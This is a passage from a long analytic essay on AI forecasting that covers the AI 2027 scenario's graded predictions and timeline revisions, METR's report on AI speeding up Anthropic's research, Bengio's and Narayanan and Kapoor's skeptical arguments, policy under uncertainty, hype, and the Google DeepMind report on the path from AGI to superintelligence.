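The predictions were least accurate on how much AI was speeding up AI research, which the rest of the story depends on. The team now thought it had overestimated this effect at the starting point, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the year. METR had also run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Most of the qualitative predictions were more accurate, though the team conceded that some were easy. For example, the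 story's description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when it was published.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the transition would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly after 2026, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

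This is a sensible way to check a scenario, and few authors do it. But it assumes that one number can measure progress through the scenario. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while benchmark progress was about a fifth of what the team had predicted, and averaging the two does not show when machines will be able to do research. The test also covers only the scenario's trend extrapolations, because none of the milestones in the takeoff model was due yet.

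The team regraded the scenario in August and put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the team had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out badly. The team also found that a political prediction had clearly failed. The chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, describes the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together and giving priority to acquiring computing power. The team saw no sign of this, although the scenario was roughly right about how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones.

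### Later dates, then earlier ones

The forecasters moved their dates a long way, both earlier and later. The table gives the year by which each thought a milestone had an even chance of happening. In the first three rows, that milestone is the automation of coding, under slightly different definitions. The exception is Kokotajlo's 2028, which is for the start of an intelligence explosion.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
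|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | about mid-2030 | 2031 |
| November 2026 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 | 2027 | no new date |

AI progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than Kokotajlo had expected. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original models, put full automation of coding three to five years later than they had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence and quoted Gary Marcus calling the original story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

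Three months later, the forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that AI's time horizon was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the horizon needed for full automation from three years to one. His impression of that one model brought his forecast forward by about one and a half doublings, or six months at the new rate.

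FutureSearch had originally forecast a later date because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions at the companies and government intervention. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written a year after the scenario, its forecaster found "an unnerving number of parallels" with real events. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a by-product of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic also restricted the model to about 40 organisations, much as the fictional company keeps its best model to itself. But FutureSearch moved its date by only one year, and still thought a superhuman coder unlikely by March 2027.

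Some of the parallels are loose. In the story, the Pentagon draws closer to the leading company, and officials push out employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon declared all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both, but a reader could equally see the opposite of what the story predicted. FutureSearch also admits that it cannot measure how many details of a story came true. A long story contains hundreds of details, so some will resemble the news whatever happens.

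By August, Kokotajlo and his colleagues preferred to forecast from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is now *u*, full automation corresponds to *U*, and the quantity *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. If uplift was only 1.2, the upper end of METR's latest measurements, the date would be a year later. The August update also used two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three by judgement. The update acknowledges that forecasters may have leaned unconsciously towards the views they already held.

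### The November report on Anthropic

The largest revision followed a METR report of 5 November 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, though human researchers were still directing the work.

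Eighty percent of a 90 percent acceleration is 72 percent, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of the scenario, on the measure that had lagged most in February. Better information may explain part of the reversal, since in February the team had to rely on surveys and on trials with older tools. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

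The team used three methods to get from the figure of 1.7 to a date. Extending the speed-ups that employees report gives mid-2028, and extending recent gains in research judgement gives mid-2027. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the team's own model many times and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. Three months earlier, however, even Kokotajlo's version of that model had given such a speed-up a probability below 4 percent. Keeping only the matching runs is correct if the model is sound. But an outcome that had a very low probability under the model is also a reason to doubt the model, and the team has not been able to establish where it went wrong.

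METR's estimate is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the acceleration. Further automation of research could make the estimate too low. Outsiders cannot check the calculation that changed the forecast most, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. One of the company's founders, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, said that publishing it would give others a road map for going faster.

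In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He also thinks anyone surprised by the report should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration.

As of December 2026, the story's most important dates are still ahead, beginning with the superhuman coder in March 2027. The team's current dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but Anthropic's chief executive called for such a slowdown in September. If the predicted advances do not arrive in 2027, the forecast may have been wrong, or companies may have deliberately slowed down. Checking whether they had reduced their research or the computing power they devote to it would help distinguish the two.

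### Ten steps at 80 percent

A scenario can match events for two years and still be unlikely to match them in the third. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

People tend to judge a more detailed story as more likely, because each added detail makes it easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the forecasters who read about Poland gave a probability more than three times as high. The invasion gave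 them a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

The 11 percent figure is too pessimistic for most real scenarios, though, because their steps are correlated. Imagine that AI progress is either generally easy or generally hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, each of the ten steps has a 98 percent chance, and if it is hard, each has a 62 percent chance. The average is still 80 percent. But the chance that all ten happen is now

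½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 41 percent.

The steps in *AI 2027* are probably correlated. If AI can do all the coding by March 2027, it is more likely to be doing research by August.

Many paths can also lead to the same outcome. Superintelligence could arrive without China stealing a model or OpenBrain winning. If there were five independent routes to superintelligence, each with an 11 percent chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44 percent. Someone can therefore think the story as written is almost certainly false and still think its outcome is quite likely. This argument supports the outcome but not the particular route or dates, which make up most of the story's persuasive power.

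Progress could also stall because of a chip shortage, a war, a law or an obstacle nobody has thought of. A story that runs smoothly to its end leaves out most of these, along with any steps its author has not noticed. Until August 2026, the team's model of the intelligence explosion omitted the time needed to retrain an AI after someone invents a better training method. Adding it made the explosion somewhat slower, and the team warned in its August update that similar omissions may remain.

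### Fiction, evidence and breaks in the trend

Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against generalising from fictional evidence. People who argue about AI often bring up films such as *The Terminator*, and even those who call the film only an illustration then reason as if its events had really happened. But the writer chose those events because they made a good story, so the film contains no information about what real machines will do.

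The warning applies more to some parts of *AI 2027* than to others. *AI 2027* comes with published models and states what would count against them, so Marcus's label "science fiction" is unfair to the trend extrapolations, which have turned out partly right. The label is fairer to the political plot. That plot draws on tabletop exercises, which show what the players thought governments would do, and many players presumably shared the scenario's assumptions. Far more people read the story than the supplements, and people remember a vivid description of an AI taking over in 2030 longer than a confidence interval that extends beyond 2100.

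Sarma and colleagues nevertheless argue that scenarios are useful in ways that probabilities are not. They point out that telling an official an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does not show her whether she could change that chance. A scenario can show where a decision would matter, as the two endings of *AI 2027* do. They also argue that planners tend to prepare for comfortable futures, and that preparing for a harder one often produces measures that also work in easier ones. They want governments to watch for discontinuities as well as extend trends. Extending a trend leaves out events such as a theft, a pause or a sudden change in who does the research. A scenario writer has to decide when each of these happens and what everyone does next, and may notice a problem that nobody had considered.

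This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it requires writing more than one. A government that had planned only for *AI 2027* would have spent mid-2026 watching for China to combine its AI projects, and would have had no plan for a dispute between the Pentagon and a leading American AI company.

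## The case against speculating: Yoshua Bengio in 2022 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted the months in which unprecedented events would happen. Three years earlier, Yoshua Bengio had objected to this kind of prediction. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. In January 2022 the newspaper La Presse reported claims that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by the middle of the century. Bengio replied in *Superintelligence* (2022), a blog post subtitled "Futurology vs. Science", that the best AI researchers could not seriously make such predictions except as part of a science fiction film.

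Bengio's main reason was that research moves at an uneven pace. Physicists have spent decades failing to unify the fundamental forces, while AI sped up after the deep learning breakthrough. AI researchers also disagreed about what would come next. He advised readers to be more skeptical of predictions that seemed more precise.

One number in the article shows why. La Presse quoted Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, as saying that the next century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. The figure goes back to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who assumed in 2001 that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, a century holds

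10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

of progress at today's rate. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead, the same sum gives 1,240 years. Nobody has an agreed unit for measuring progress in general, so nobody can say which doubling time is right. Kurzweil was not the first to try this. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal mining to technology and even thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

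Bengio accepted some conjectures about superhuman machines. He was confident that people could build AI at least as intelligent as themselves, because the brain is a machine, and somewhat more intelligent, because AI could have more memory and data and fewer of our biases. He was much less sure about machines "wildly more intelligent" than people. Many problems in computing get exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more items. This limits brute force, but it may not limit useful intelligence much, because a good approximate answer is often enough. For example, programs beat the best human Go players even though no computer can search through every possible game.

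He ended with policy. Because nobody knew how fast AI would advance, governments should start regulating it right away.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months, and in May he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In essays and testimony that year, he explained that he had thought human-level AI was probably decades away, but ChatGPT's command of language persuaded him that it could be much closer. He also admitted that he had been calm earlier partly because researchers like to think well of their own work.

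Bengio now estimated that superhuman AI was roughly five to twenty years away, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2022 that such predictions had no scientific basis. If no such AI exists by 2043, he will have been wrong. But he followed his own advice about false precision by giving a wide range and presenting it as his own estimate. He no longer held that researchers should decline to name dates, though he still argued that ignorance about the pace is a reason to act early.

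Bengio changed his mind because ChatGPT did something he had expected to take much longer, and a reasoned conjecture ought to change in response to such an observation. He had good evidence that his old estimate was too late, but nothing about ChatGPT showed whether the new one should be twenty years or forty.

### From invention to daily use

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It is the best-known case for expecting slower change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything over several decades. They argue that better models affect the world only after companies turn them into products, people learn to use them, and organisations change to take advantage of them. They do not expect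 AI research itself to stall.

The table follows a set of slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, with software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials of whether users do better work | Unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning, safety |
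| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

Safety slows adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals did adopt a more complex tool, from the medical software company Epic, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It had done well in the company's own tests partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

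Even without such dangers, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this use would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent if AI made those hours 25 percent more productive. The share of people who have tried a tool is therefore a poor measure of its effect on the economy.

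Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Their owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. They benefited more when they put small motors wherever they needed power and rearranged the building around the production line. These changes also required different training, hiring and management.

This history supports the claim that access to a technology is not enough, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI will take as long. Electricity could not design a better factory, whereas an AI system might draw up the new layout, write the training manual and answer workers' questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a lack of ideas seldom holds back hospitals or courts. They would say these institutions need permission, trials and someone to take responsibility, none of which a more capable AI system supplies.

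### Whether superintelligence is a useful concept

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent because nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, least of all across species. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people have gained power mainly through tools, and AI is another tool.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so anyone defining AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's head of AI, proposed testing whether it could turn $100,000 into $1 million. A machine could pass one test and fail the other, and engineering cannot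 settle which test matters more. But the paper also counts health as a thick concept, and doctors can still tell that some people are very ill.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by citing a 2017 parody that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a snake can be longer than a person and weigh less, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

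The parody refutes the argument from measurement but not the argument about power, because a superintelligence without access to money, machines or people willing to follow its advice might change very little. Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument applies even if superintelligence is defined by performance. A machine can far surpass people at a task only if the task allows performance well above the human level. Chess does, because more calculation produces better moves, but predicting a fair coin toss does not. They think most real tasks allow little improvement on human performance, and they propose two predictions to test this: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

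Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to bring people to the limit of forecasting skill. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that they were not talking about biology, since human ability includes polls, statistics and AI itself. Better AI therefore improves human forecasting too. This makes the prediction harder to refute than it first appears, because forecasters who use a good enough AI system can match it by copying its answer, which is why the word "simple" in their condition about software matters so much. The Hindustan Times has since reported that AI beats some of the best human forecasters. That counts against the prediction, though it does not settle how AI would do against a trained team.

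Even if "AI as Normal Technology" is right about elections and persuasion, a machine could still far surpass people at mathematics, programming, hacking and chemistry. It would not strictly be a superintelligence, because it would not excel at virtually all tasks, but most of the hopes and fears about superintelligence would apply to it.

### Whether "normal technology" is a conjecture

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The prediction goes beyond the available evidence, so it is as much speculation as *AI 2027* is. It is reasoned speculation because they state its basis, the history of earlier technologies. They describe it as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

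Narayanan and Kapoor are reluctant to say more. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they said that such scenarios only make sense within the other side's worldview. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. That is a fair limit, and Popper would have approved. But their forecast of "decades" already implies that machines will not have taken over most work by 2035.

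In the newsletter they restated their thesis in what they called an "almost tautological" form. They said that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to shape them. Most people can agree with this, but it doesn't imply that the process will take decades, and readers who accept the first claim may think they have accepted the second. The distinction between development and deployment is also less clear inside an AI company, which can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

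They also wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. The thesis is still refutable in Popper's sense, because it is about effects on society, and a sudden loss of most office jobs would refute it. It would be much harder to confirm, since the slowest stage is supposed to last for decades.

Their treatment of recursive improvement has shifted. The 2025 essay held that the argument was "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Five months later, in a footnote, they acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July conference speech, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps from recursive improvement. He still denied that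 any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the framework now makes an exception for the intelligence explosion that Good, Chalmers and Kokotajlo wrote about, which it previously claimed to cover.

Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan seems to expect something very similar to AGI within a few decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered "decades" a fast forecast. Both camps now expect progress at speeds that would have seemed extreme in 2015.

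Fisher and Severini divide the participants in this kind of dispute into "transformationalists", who believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They think the two camps disagree mainly about history, in particular how technology changes in the long run, and less about technical facts. In their view, anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has a heavy burden of argument. The same standard should apply to anyone who is sure it will be slow, because both sides rely on choosing the right precedent.

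### The evidence of 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was found with the company's Claude model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* links the announcement to a new round of warnings. The Navier–Stokes solution in September had already shown that AI can go beyond what people had managed in mathematics, which many considered a test of original thought.

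Businesses have moved more slowly. Fortune, citing Census Bureau figures, reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In a survey the consulting firm McKinsey published in August 2026, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had not risen from 37 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor can cite both results as support. Mathematics has few of the obstacles they describe, since a proof doesn't require patients, a licence or a factory, and a computer can often check it. They predicted fast progress in methods and slow progress in use, which is roughly what happened. But AI's success in mathematics does count against their view that few important tasks are like chess. Mathematics turned out to have plenty of room for performance above the human level, and nobody knows how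 many other subjects do.

The adoption figures also support their side less clearly than it seems. A count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and the rapid growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue shows that some customers were using a great deal of AI. Reaching a quarter of businesses in four years is also quick compared with electricity. In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power in American factories. Using a chatbot is much easier than rewiring a factory, so the comparison shows only that the first steps have been faster this time, and on Narayanan's account the slow part has hardly begun.

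Software engineering is a better test because AI has gone furthest there. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that AI already writes most code and that the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. AI has mostly shortened the building. If building took no time, a project would still take two thirds as long as before, so engineers would finish only 1.5 times as many projects in the same period.

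Mounk asked why AI should not take over the other two thirds within ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around it. If AI did half of that work, the factor would rise from 1.5 to 3. Narayanan's answer depends heavily on accountability, since somebody has to be responsible when the software fails. That is a strong reason to keep some people, but it doesn't establish how many are needed, and one person can be responsible for a lot of work.

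The AI Futures Project considers all such averages irrelevant. It thinks the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the most important of these are the AI companies, the government and the military. A hospital committee may take years to approve a sepsis tool while its doctors ask ChatGPT about their patients on their own phones. The two sides cite different figures for how many doctors do this. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

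METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research fits the view that AI companies are the fastest adopters of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people were still directing that research. Their index of essays, *At a glance*, lists an August 2026 report, based on two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

So the evidence of 2026 fits rapid change inside a few companies and slow change in most others, which both sides expected. They disagree about whether the rapid change can spread to the other companies. Their standard example is self-driving cars, which Narayanan and Kapoor note took more than two decades because developers could not let an unsafe car learn from its mistakes on public roads. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so future AI may need less practice. But the teenager has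 already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and a fault in an AI driver, unlike a fault in one teenager's driving, could appear in a million cars on the same day. Even if an AI system learned faster, its developers would still have to convince regulators that it was safe, and regulators might reasonably ask for as many test miles as before.

### Policy when nobody knows the pace

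Bengio and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor all start from the fact that nobody knows what AI will do next, but they reach opposite policies. Bengio came to support a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor want what they call resilience: a free press, competent institutions, better measurement of AI's effects, and defences that work against many kinds of shock. They oppose keeping advanced AI in a few hands because this would concentrate power and make any shock more sudden when the technology spread. They argue that measures designed for superintelligence would do real harm if AI turns out to be normal. A review in Jotwell notes that this argument still allows laws against existing harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

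Resilience is attractive because it would help in most futures, including some of the bad ones. It does not remove the need to estimate the chance of the worst ones. Let *q* be the probability that AI soon becomes uncontrollable unless governments restrict it. Let *L* be the loss if they fail to restrict it in that case, and *C* the cost of restricting it needlessly. If restriction works, it is worth its cost when

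*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or *q* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

The threshold is 10 percent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as needless restriction, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Someone who rejects drastic measures is acting as though *q* is below the threshold, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that existing estimates of *q* are too unreliable to guide policy. Their better argument is that restriction would make the eventual shock worse, in which case even a high *q* would not justify it.

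### Motives and truth

Another kind of critic asks who gains from talk of superintelligence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which creates a short rush to invest and then disappoints, from "deep hype", whose promises are too distant and vague for anyone to check. On this account, vagueness helps companies because one that promises to transform civilisation can change its product without breaking its promise, whereas one that promises a new kind of insulin fails visibly if the drug does not work. Venture capital suits such promises because it funds firms that are not yet profitable in the hope of enormous growth.

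O'Sullivan makes the charge more bluntly in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine Noema. He writes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it, and that the warnings make them look indispensable. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect warehouse workers whom software monitors by the minute and content moderators traumatized by the material they review. The essay makes Nordmann's argument about scarce concern and adds a claim about who benefits from the distraction.

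Some of his evidence is weak. One of his three examples of governments preoccupied with future systems is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump had revoked almost a year before the essay appeared. He also says that AGI is always about five to twenty years away, but in Grace's surveys the expected wait has shortened from one survey to the next. Belsunces Gonçalves's description of promises that nobody can check fits "AGI will benefit all of humanity" much better than *AI 2027*, whose forecasters have published grades of their own predictions.

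The larger difficulty is that a motive for saying something does not make it false. A drug company profits from praising its drug whether or not the drug works. What a motive can do is make the praise worthless as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that AGI is near, and you believe a company would announce that it is near with probability 0.95 if this were true and 0.90 if it were not. After the announcement, your probability should be

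(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 31 percent.

You have learned almost nothing from the announcement, so you have good reason to ignore it, but your probability has not fallen. Any change in that probability has to come from evidence that does not depend on the company's word, such as proofs that mathematicians can read.

The profit motive also doesn't explain the views of many of the people involved. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote, Bengio is an academic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the month he signed the statement about extinction. Doubters have motives too. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but neither readers' wishes nor OpenAI's share price has any bearing on who is right about AGI.

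Motives do matter when someone has to rely on testimony or decide whose advice to take. An official who cannot inspect an unreleased model has to ask the company about it, and should care what the company stands to gain. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. O'Sullivan's question about who gets to decide what kinds of AI people build is also a good one, and it would be just as urgent if superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2030.

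### Forecasts that change what happens

One of O'Sullivan's claims bears on whether predictions about AGI are true. He argues that as money flows to AGI, other AI research is left underfunded, and the future comes to match the prediction "not because the prediction was accurate, but because it commanded resources".

Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that helped fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set out what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and by when. A firm that made lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, knew its rivals were working to the same schedule and its customers would leave if it fell behind. Chip designers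 planned for chips that did not exist yet. Everyone kept to the schedule because they expected everyone else to, and Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

But besides belief, progress required the industry to keep adding researchers, and each new generation of chips had to be physically possible. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and belief in faster chips could not overcome that limit.

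Something similar could be true of AGI. Imagine that the chance of AGI by some date is 10 percent if no investor believes in it and 70 percent if all of them are certain, because belief pays for chips and researchers. If *p* is the probability that investors accept, the actual probability is

*f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*.

A famous executive now announces that the probability is 80 percent, and investors believe him. Their money raises the actual probability to 58 percent. His forecast is still too high, but it is much closer to the actual probability than it would have been if he had kept quiet. The only forecast that remains correct once everyone believes it is 25 percent, since *f*(0.25) = 0.25. An honest forecaster with a large audience would have to look for that number, but in reality nobody knows the formula.

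If AGI were technically impossible with any methods people could find in time, *f* would be zero for every *p*, however enthusiastic people were. Something like this has happened in AI before. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and converse. The United States and Britain started similar programmes, partly from fear of falling behind, but none of the programmes produced such a machine. Fisher and Severini describe the same competitive pressure today: once people believe that AGI will transform society, each has a reason to build it first. This pressure explains the spending but does not guarantee a result. It also creates a problem for O'Sullivan, who presents superintelligence as both a story that serves its tellers and a self-fulfilling prophecy. If money can fulfil the prophecy, the machine is technically possible,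 and the people who warned about it had a point.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* uses the "millennium bug" as a warning against dramatic language. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and people predicted an apocalypse when 1999 turned into 2000. The article argues that the panic made a repairable fault seem beyond human control. Yet it also says the repairs took substantial work, and the alarm was presumably one reason organisations paid for them. The quiet New Year cannot show whether the warnings were exaggerated, because programmers had acted on them.

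Warnings about superintelligence may work the same way. After Alpöge's announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to stop treating it as inevitable. O'Sullivan's theory implies that such a warning should help companies like Meta avoid regulation. But Common Dreams reports that within a day, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari was calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress passed a ban and other countries followed, Wang's forecast could turn out to be wrong because people had believed it.

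## Google DeepMind's 2026 report on the path from AGI to superintelligence

AI companies profit from talk of superintelligence, so their publications about it deserve the most weight where outsiders can check them. In June 2026, fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg, published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a long report on what might follow AGI. They have since revised it to cover events up to November. They extend the trends of the past decade toward superintelligence, and they use a mathematical theory of the best possible agent, together with physics and logic, to investigate what no machine could do.

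The report does not predict when AGI will arrive. It also assumes that people will find a way to keep such machines safe, which it admits is a large assumption. This assumption directly affects the path to superintelligence, because a laboratory could make little use of a machine researcher it could not trust.

### A machine that outperforms a research field

The report defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so at least ten times faster. For 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less. An ASI must also manage this in virtually every field, so programs such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, do not qualify. Millions of copies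 of a system working together may count as one ASI.

The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without this condition, they could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem.

The definition is clear, but nobody could test a system against it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this, and think people might not recognise an ASI if they had one. A partial substitute would be to try the system on problems that whole fields have already worked on for decades. AI has now solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. But a hundred such successes in mathematics would not establish superiority in medicine or diplomacy, which the definition also requires.

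### Ten billion times in ten years

The extrapolation concerns effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms get three times as much out of the same computing power. Together these give

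1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

The report rounds this yearly growth factor down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth is a factor of 10¹⁰, or ten billion, so for every copy of an AI system that can run today, ten billion could run a decade later, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

The calculation raises the yearly figure to the tenth power, so small changes to it have a large effect on the total. Halving it divides the total by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

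| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The three estimates, unrounded | 11.25 | 32 billion |
| Rounded down | 10 | 10 billion |
| Half the rounded figure | 5 | 10 million |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 3.4 million |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75 | 550,000 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 | 33 trillion |

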